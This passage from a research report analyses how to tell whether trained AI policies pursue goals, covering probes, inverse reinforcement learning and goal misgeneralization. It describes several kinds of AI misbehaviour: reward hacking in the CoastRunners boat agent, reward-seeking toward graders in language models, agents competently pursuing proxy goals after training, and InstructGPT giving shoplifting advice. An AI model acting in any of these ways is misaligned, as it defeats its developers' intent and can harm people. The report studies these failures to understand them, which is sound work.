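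The causal criterion also has implications for what is inside the system, because a policy that responds well to enough different changes must contain, in some form, information about causes and effects in its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patients have diseases that an outside researcher cannot observe. The researcher can change how common the diseases are and see how the doctor's treatments adapt. From those adaptations alone, an algorithm can recover how the diseases are distributed and how one causes another. The recovery is exact if the doctor always adapts optimally, and in simulations it remained accurate even for doctors who adapted fairly badly.

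### Whether the network represents the outcome

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency based on Kenton and colleagues' and makes a link to the system's internals explicit. One of its conditions is that the system can represent the relationships between actions and outcomes. The internal criterion also requires that a representation of one outcome drives the choice of action.

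The planner meets this criterion by construction. Part of it stores the exit's position, and if an engineer changed the stored position from right to left, the planner would turn left. The memorized route stores the colour of the walls, and the always-right rule doesn't need to store anything. Unlike the predictive criterion, the internal one distinguishes the planner from the memorized route even in the training mazes.

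Nobody knows in advance where to look in a trained neural network. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's internal activity. Finding the fact is not enough, because in the training mazes a probe could learn to read "the exit is on the right" with perfect accuracy from a network that had memorized the route. The network represents red, and red always went with right. The researcher has to test the probe in mazes where the colour and the exit no longer match, and then check that changing the representation changes the turn. Experiments of this kind on networks that may be planning are the best available evidence for the internal criterion.

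A policy might also reach outcomes reliably without representing them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice that had learned to visit a series of places. Some of the mice's brain activity tracked their progress through the task. A mouse that keeps track of its progress can behave in a goal-directed way without a separate representation of the goal. If that is right, failing to find a stored goal in a policy shows only that the policy doesn't work like the planner.

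### The argument that no measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers look at behaviour or inside the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases where every policy does equally well at the goal. If the mouse's grid has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy collects black holes equally well. MEG is zero in such cases, and they object that this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But zero is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, since a mouse in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether it likes cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard consider these problems fairly easy to fix, and mention a proposal to first estimate what a system can do and then assess how fully it uses those abilities for a given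 goal.

Their next premise is that goals have no definite scope. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food, or an end to its hunger. Its run fits each of these equally well, and someone can always propose a more detailed goal. This premise is the hardest to answer because it is true of people as well. But many of the alternatives predict different behaviour, which an experimenter can test by offering bread or feeding the mouse first. No feasible test can separate some pairs of goals, but which of them is right doesn't matter for predicting what the mouse will do in the situations that anyone expects.

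They then point out that the standard models describe one agent in a world that doesn't respond to it strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits MEG and similar measures in practice, but it doesn't make the answer subjective. The best move in a chess position isn't a matter of opinion either, even when nobody can compute it.

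Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the internal criterion. The networks sorted data points and didn't act in any environment, so calling their tasks goals is a stretch. Raw weights are also a poor place to look, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Probes usually read a network's activity while it processes an input, and Rajcic and Søgaard didn't test that.

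They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while being aware only that it is searching for something yellow. But this example can support the opposite conclusion. Unlike a mouse that responds to cheese, one that responds only to yellow will run to a yellow lid. There is a fact about which kind a given mouse is, and an observer who describes the yellow-seeking mouse as looking for cheese will mispredict its behavior when the grid contains a yellow lid.

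Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Others accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a goal depends on the frame. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. A train's speed is also relative, usually to the ground, but two people who agree on that can measure it and get the same answer. Likewise, two observers who agree on the mazes and the outcome will both find that the memorized route scores 0.69 in training and 0 after the change.

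So the argument shows that a policy has no single true degree of goal-directedness, independent of any choice of outcomes and situations. An observer's goal explanation can still be wrong, because whether the planner will turn left when the exit moves left doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings, but they prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations without defining goals in advance. Other researchers look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with probes of the network.

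### Reward and what the policy pursues

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy's goal need not be the reward it was trained on. Training on a reward doesn't by itself produce a reward optimizer, which Turner defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the environment.

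Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot's network wasn't computing anything about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it.

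Training selects policies that get a lot of reward, but those policies need not aim for reward. Turner compares this to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes, although people mostly pursue other things. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. In the T-junction mazes, the planner and the memorized route got exactly the same reward, and neither represents reward.

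According to textbook theorems, some learning algorithms end up with a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Turner points out that these theorems require far more exploration than any real agent could do. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Even where such a theorem applies, it describes how much reward the policy gets, not whether the policy represents reward.

In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends a version of the selection argument. If a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever will lead to reward will tend to do better than one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that the two policies nearly always differ a little. An agent that learns from human ratings can usually do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve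 Byrnes replies that an agent may come to care about the task first, and then avoid the experiences that would have taught it to care about reward instead.

These objections are strongest when the reward doesn't always match the task during training and the network already has a concept of reward. A maze-runner meets neither condition, and the objections give no reason to think that it wants the reward. A language model may meet both, since it has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says that his essay doesn't analyse this case, so whether a particular model seeks reward has to be tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies to a model on a particular range of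 inputs, since the same model may think about graders in one kind of task and not in another. In most situations, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that is trying to do what its developers want. To distinguish them, a researcher has to create a situation in which the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

The essay *Two Notions of a Goal* suggests that the word "goal" causes trouble here because it has two meanings. It can mean a success metric, which a learning process uses to evaluate and adjust an agent's behaviour, or a target state, which the agent's actions are meant to bring about. People keep learning all their lives, so in them the two operate together. Once a policy's training has stopped, only target states can still guide its actions. Of the three maze-runners, only the planner has the exit as a target state.

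## Why observed behaviour does not settle the goal

The planner's builder knows that it is heading for the exit, but someone who has only watched it run has to infer that goal from the efficient path it took there. The inference can be wrong, because a different goal, or a rule with no goal, could have produced the same path. Even an observer who has the goal right can mispredict the planner, because its behaviour also depends on its model of how the world works.

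### Different goals behind the same path

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of inverse planning. A program observes an agent and searches for a reward function that would make its actions optimal or nearly optimal. "Reward" here again means what the observer supposes the agent values, not the score used in training. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that used this method to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

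Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons for this. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because changing the units of a reward function or adding a constant to it alters no decision. For example, an agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every environment as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No observation can distinguish the two, but an observer loses nothing by treating them as having the same goal.

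Amin and Singh include a more troublesome case in the same category. If an agent values every place equally, all its actions are equally good, so anything it does is optimal. No series of experiments can rule out the possibility that an agent is like this. They therefore require a method to find the right reward function only when the agent has preferences. That is reasonable when studying a mouse or a shopper, but someone observing a trained policy also wants to know whether it is pursuing anything.

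Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions explain everything the agent has done so far but would lead it to act differently in a different environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Knowing the agent's move from every square of that grid isn't enough to tell which is true. When the experimenter rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

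Watching for longer in the first grid would not have helped. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour generate the same data, so no method that uses only those data can tell them apart. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data also leave the reward undetermined in situations the agent never reaches. For a trained policy, those include situations that a distribution shift brings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect this ambiguity to trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

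Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. In the two-goal example, an agent heading for goal A in the north steps north with probability 0.88 and east with probability 0.12. An observer could therefore assign it a reward of −0.13 for each step north and −2.13 for each step east. In the softmax model that Rawat and Rust use, these rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, but they do not include a destination. If goal A were moved to the east, an agent with these rewards would still go north 88% of the time. A reward function can therefore fit the observed behaviour perfectly and predict behaviour in a changed environment no better than imitation does.

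The remedy is to observe the agent in environments where its actions have different effects. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, if they differ enough. They also describe experiments with a simulated four-legged ant. A program that learned to imitate a demonstrator's walk failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs. Another program learned a reward function that separated the value of an outcome from the way the original body reached it, and an ant with two working legs learned to crawl using that function. The second program's mathematical guarantee holds only if the reward depends solely on where the agent is and actions have no random effects.

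Amin and Singh work out how an experimenter should choose environments to learn what an agent values. Suppose the experimenter can give the agent's actions any effects. The agent first chooses between staying in one place and moving to another, which shows which it values more. One experiment can pair half of the places with the other half, so a few rounds find the favourite, and a few more find the least favourite. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best place and the worst. The odds at which it switches give that place's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places and of the precision required.

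Nobody can rearrange a real environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of many standard attempts to infer these values was still off by more than 5 on some square. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats choosing the environment as a way to elicit the agent's reward, which a learner who only watches cannot do.

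### Assuming that the agent is rational

All these methods assume that the agent acts optimally, apart perhaps from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

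Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that an agent's goal cannot be inferred from its behaviour without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a maze-runner goes straight to the exit. It may want to reach the exit and plan well. It may want to stay inside and always choose the worst action for that purpose. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that produces these moves whatever the reward, which makes it a device in this report's sense.

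Preferring the simplest explanation does not justify choosing the first one, though most people would choose it because the others seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both planner and reward. Reversing both parts takes only a few extra characters, so the agent that wants the exit and the agent that perversely wants the opposite are about equally simple. The planner that ignores rewards is about as simple, or simpler, because any program that specifies a reward and a planner already determines the behaviour, and a short addition turns that behaviour into a planner that needs no reward.

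Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation of human behaviour is longer than the contrived ones because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They admit that this part of the argument is mostly qualitative. It also applies less well to a maze-runner, whose planning might take only a few lines to describe. But in that case the explanations are equally simple, so simplicity still doesn't favour the one that mentions the exit.

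People still judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what behaviour is sensible and which goals are likely, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Inverse planning includes such an assumption when it requires β to be positive, so that agents tend towards their goals rather than away from them.

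Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows what the agent does in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. The agent's values remain unsettled, and someone who wants to act on its behalf needs to know them. An operator usually has to predict a machine from a small sample of its behaviour, and the assumption about its rationality then affects the prediction. Suppose the runner passes a nearby exit and walks to a distant one. If it plans well, it will probably ignore the near exit again, but if it is short-sighted, it will take that exit once somebody puts it in plain view.

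Even small errors in this assumption can lead to a very wrong reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for errors about how actions work and about the agent's discount factor, which expresses how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. For example, suppose the distant exit is 50 steps further away than the near one. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the runner's choice implies that it values the distant exit at least 1.7 times as much as the near one. If each step reduces it by 5%, the choice implies at least 13 times as much.

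### A rule with no goal

The inverse-planning formula can't show that an agent has no goal. To see how much this matters, we can add a device that follows the rule "always go north" to the two-goal example, with a prior of 0.1 for the device and 0.45 for each goal. To allow for more steps, we also move A to ten squares north and B to ten squares east. With β = 1, an agent heading for A still steps north with probability 0.88, and one heading for B with probability 0.12.

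The device goes north every time. After two steps north, the rule's share is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45 × 0.88² + 0.45 × 0.12²) = 0.22

The table continues the calculation and compares it with the calculation of an observer who considers only the two goals. In the last two rows, somebody swaps the goals after the second step, so A is ten squares east of the agent and B is ten squares north.

| What the observer sees | Goal A | Goal B | Always north | Goal A, if the observer leaves out the rule |
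|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two steps north | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Five steps north | 0.70 | under 0.01 | 0.30 | over 0.99 |
| Two steps north, goals swapped, one step north | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Two steps north, goals swapped, one step east | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0 | over 0.99 |

Between the second step and the fifth, the observer who leaves out the rule becomes almost certain of goal A, while the observer who includes it raises its probability from 0.22 to 0.30. Both reason correctly from their assumptions. Each step north is strong evidence against B, and the first observer considers only A and B, so the probability B loses goes to A. The rule becomes more probable relative to A because it predicts every step with certainty, whereas an agent heading for A sometimes slips.

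This drift towards the rule would almost disappear if the agent were more reliable. With β = 3, the rule's probability would stay at about 0.18 however many steps north the agent took. So in the original layout, the observer can't exclude the rule by watching for longer, unless the agent happens to step another way.

Swapping the goals separates the two explanations because the rule still predicts a step north, while goal A now predicts a step east. One step east eliminates the rule. One step north changes the odds between the rule and goal A as much as about 17 steps north did before the swap. An observer who leaves out the rule would treat that step north as a slip and still give goal A a probability of 0.88.

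The starting probability of 0.1 is only an example, and the one rule used here stands in for the very many in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A longer rule could also go north in the first layout and east in the second. No finite number of layouts excludes every such rule, but the rule must become longer and more arbitrary with each new layout the agent handles well, while the goal explanation stays the same.

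### Knowing the goal is not enough

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has none of these problems. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to work best, that the observer knows what counts as working well, and that the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in the training environment. The observer can see all those effects too, but can't see the agent's internal model of what causes them. That model determines what the agent will do when the environment changes.

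In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. In the training data, it is 1 for 40% of patients. The system is then used on patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

| Share of all patients with a good outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 0.6 | 0.4 |
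| In training, counting only those whose blood pressure was 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, according to model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, according to model 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly. They differ over the 60% of patients whose blood pressure would be 0 without the extra drug, because the training data never show how those patients respond when their blood pressure is 1. In model 1, two-thirds of them do well on treatment 1 and none on treatment 2. In model 2, none do well on treatment 1 and all do well on treatment 2. A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 2. An observer would probably have predicted treatment 1, which did better in training both overall and among patients whose blood pressure was already 1.

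Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the expected benefit of one action minus that of another, according to the agent's own model. To find the smallest possible gap, the observer assumes the worst about one treatment and the best about the other for the patients whose response nobody has seen. Treatment 1 must help at least the 0.4 of patients it helped in training when their blood pressure was 1. Treatment 2 could help the corresponding 0.2 and all of the unseen 0.6, for a total of 0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 2 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

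The theorem makes this a general test for changes that fix some part of the environment at a known value. An observer can rule out an action if and only if, across all internal models that fit the observations, the worst case for some other action is better than the best case for this one. If no other action meets this condition, the action is best under at least one of those models and not best under at least one other.

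The test can succeed when the new condition was already common in training. Suppose that 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 2 for 40%. If the drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at 1, treatment 1 would help at least 72% of all patients. Treatment 2 would help at most 46%, which is 36% plus the 10% whose blood pressure was not 1 in training. The observer could therefore be sure that the system won't choose treatment 2. With the same success rates, the observer can't rule out treatment 2 once the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 falls below about 71%. If that share is half or less, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even if one always worked for those patients and the other never did.

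Bellot and colleagues also find that the range of possible gaps narrows if the agent has learned the effects of its actions in several environments, including some where an experimenter fixed part of the condition. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, no action can be ruled out, whatever the training data. The range widens if the agent's goal differs slightly from the one the observer assumes. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The lowest possible gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to the recorded outcome, both lower limits fall to −1, the lowest value a gap can take, and the training data give no information about the choice.

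These are worst-case results that count every internal model that fits the observed behaviour, however odd. An observer may have good reason to think one model much more likely than another, for instance because similar drugs work in similar ways, and can then make a reasonable bet. But those reasons come from knowledge of medicine or of the system's training, not from watching it treat more of the original patients. The theorem also assumes an agent that always acts on a consistent model of the world. The agent that memorized a route and responds only to the colour of the walls doesn't act on such a model, so an observer who assumes it does will consider the wrong set of possibilities.

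### Choosing what to watch next

An observation can help to settle a goal only if the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. Watching the runner in another hundred red mazes would show only how often it slips and how reliable it is in such mazes. That is useful if the runner will only face mazes like these, and Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity of the reward is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

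The most useful test depends on which explanations are still possible:

- If the observer is unsure which of two places the agent is after, the places should be in different directions, or at different distances, so that the agent has to choose between them.
- If the agent may only be repeating its usual actions, the experimenter should move the goal and leave everything else as it was.
- If the agent's beliefs about causes are in doubt, the experimenter should fix the feature that will be fixed in use, such as blood pressure, and see what the agent does.

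Observers don't always need to settle the goal. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some predictions about a changed environment are the same under every reward function that fits the data. If "get to the exit" and "get to the north side" both lead through the same door, an operator who only has to keep that door clear doesn't need to know which goal the agent has.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment, as a person might after looking around. A frozen policy no longer learns, so it may be unable to act competently there. If the exit moves to the south wall and the runner stops or bumps into a corner, that is a capability failure, and it gives the observer little evidence about which outcome the runner was pursuing in the north.

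## Goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of another goal

If somebody moves the exit to the south wall, the maze-runner may still take the shortest route to the north side, avoid every dead end on the way, and then search a solid wall for a gap. It still runs mazes well, but it no longer gets out. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and in 2022 they published the first demonstrations of it in reinforcement learning agents.

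### A definition and two neighbouring failures

They define goal misgeneralization as an agent getting little reward in an environment unlike its training because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimize the behavioural objective. The maze-runner's intended objective is reaching the exit, and its behavioural objective is something like reaching the north side.

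A capability failure also brings little reward, but the runner would stop or bump into a corner. The difference matters when fixing the problem. Suppose the runner plans its route using a learned model of how mazes work and a stored target. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of mazes would probably reduce capability failures, but it could make things worse if the target is wrong, because the runner would plan more competently towards the wrong place.

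In other cases the reward itself is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that Amodei and colleagues trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The targets that earned points kept reappearing, so the agent learned to go in circles hitting them instead of finishing the course. It scored 20% more than human players on average. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the designers reward the right thing, and the agent's reward drops after the distribution shift.

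Telling goal misgeneralization apart from a flawed reward requires knowing what the reward favoured. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, a language model whose developers used human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If its training rarely included such questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded advice like this, and the paper does not settle which explanation is right.

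They also widen the definition to cover any learning system, and require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. It counts as capable if a little further training or a different prompt would get it to do the task well. If a runner couldn't find a southern exit even after brief retraining, that would be a capability failure, whatever goal it seemed to be pursuing.

### Coins, cheese and keys

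Langosco and colleagues adapted three games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen, and the levels varied too much for them to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to other places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped and dodged its way to the right-hand end, and generally ignored the coin. When they trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in 2% of the levels, the agents were much better at going for the coin, and raising that percentage helped more.

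In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within an area around the corner, so going to the exact corner no longer always worked. The mice kept relying on the location until that area was quite large.

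In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). This would be goal misgeneralization if the designers had wanted an agent that collects lines, but a success if they had wanted one that collects yellow things, and the training reward would have been the same in either case.

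In Keys and Chests, the agent picks up keys and uses one to open each chest, and only the chests earn points. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

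### Where "it wants the coin" goes wrong

Someone who watches an agent train on CoinRun will probably say that it wants the coin. That explanation correctly predicts its behaviour on every training level, but so does "it wants to get to the right-hand end". The mistake is to infer that getting the coin is the agent's goal from the fact that its behaviour is efficient for getting the coin.

The error can be hard to see even after the coin has moved. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. To see how much of this was accidental, they also ran a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. That program got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because many coins lie in the path of anything that travels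 right.

To calculate what an observer could learn from these levels, suppose the observer starts out 95% sure that the agent wants the coin and 5% sure that it heads right. Assume that an agent that wants the coin gets it in 95% of the new levels, and that one that heads right gets it in 55.5%.

| What the observer has seen | Probability that it wants the coin |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 |
| 1,000 training levels | 0.95 |
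| Then one moved coin, which the agent collects | 0.97 |
| Instead, one moved coin, which the agent misses | 0.68 |
| Two moved coins, both missed | 0.19 |

Watching the agent succeed in the thousand training levels doesn't change the observer's confidence in the wrong explanation, and seeing it succeed in a new level slightly increases that confidence. At the success rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, an observer who watched three new levels would have about one chance in five of seeing the agent collect the coin in all three.

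The agent's remaining competence also makes the failure hard to notice. An operator who checks whether the agent falls into holes, hits enemies or hesitates will find that it does so no more than before. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent's own uncertainty could reveal the failure. When the agent was unusually unsure of its next action, it could ask for help from a second agent that had trained with moved coins. This improved its scores, but asking at random moments worked better. The agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin.

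To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when the agent should ask for help. One saw the screen, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the CoinRun agent's internal activity, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, "it wants the coin" was already false during training, even though it predicted the agent's behavior perfectly.

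### A formal check

Langosco et al. make "acts capably" precise using Orseau et al.'s comparison of agents and devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour there better than assuming that it follows fixed rules (M_agent > M_device).

They tried this in a simple grid where the possible goals included every open square. They generated four kinds of path and calculated the probability that each came from an agent.

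| Path | Reaches the intended goal? | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is in its training position | Yes | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the training position, after the goal has moved | No | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new starting point, until it happens on the one route it knows | Rarely | 0.07 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | Yes | 0.9999 |

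The comparison separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure, as it should. It doesn't distinguish a policy with the right goal from one with the wrong goal, so the definition also requires low reward. The evidence is limited because the researchers constructed these paths to match the behaviours they wanted to distinguish. They didn't apply the check to the network that plays CoinRun, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For the trained agents, the evidence of a goal comes from observing their behaviour.

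### Why agents learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work elsewhere, since otherwise it will memorize moves and fail altogether after a shift. There must also be a proxy, such as the right-hand end of the level, that correlates with the intended goal in training but can stop doing so later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but an agent trained under them may still learn the intended goal.

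Which goal the agent learns depends on what the network and the learning algorithm pick up most readily. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why the agent often learns the proxy. The proxy may depend on a simpler feature, as "right" is simpler than "wherever the coin is". It may also come up more often. An agent in Keys and Chests meets keys throughout the level and needs one to open a chest, so picking up keys is easier to learn than opening chests.

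Training may not remove a proxy goal even if the proxy sometimes fails during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using the example of a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in one corner. If one level in 1,000 has the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. A training process that accepts any policy within 1% of the best possible score can therefore produce this mouse. They prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ is no larger than the shortfall that training allows.

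The proxy may also be something no observer would think of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They found that shrinking the screen image for the agent made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original 89% didn't come from a fair choice between colour and shape. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

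But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line instead of a red one, many of the agents chose the line over the yellow gem. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that each agent had learned to find the yellow line mainly through one of these two channels. An agent relying on the red channel can hardly see a green line, so it goes for the gem. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, could change an agent's preference. "It prefers colour to shape" describes most of these agents in the original test, but it wrongly predicts what many of them do when the line is green.

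Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more consistent preferences in a larger experiment. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and in most cases then trained them further on a second object. They tested 108 of these agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object, calculated from some of the pairs, should predict its choices in the others. The scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of those other pairs, although nothing in training had required consistency.

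Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the first result with the gem. After the second stage, agents also still valued what they had learned to value in the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned much less about the new object's other feature. An observer who knows only the latest training task would miss this effect of the earlier one. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a weakness because the seed made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. Having many similar agents partly makes up for this.

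### The same failure in other systems

Shah and colleagues found goal misgeneralization in an agent that nobody had designed to show it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner too, moving skilfully around obstacles and losing more and more reward, even though it could observe its reward. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

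The agent that followed the bad partner did worse than one acting at random. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only low reward, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent can fall short of the best result without doing harm, and that it does harm only when the result is worse than if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the agent that follows the bad partner does harm, while the CoinRun agent that misses a coin is useless but not harmful.

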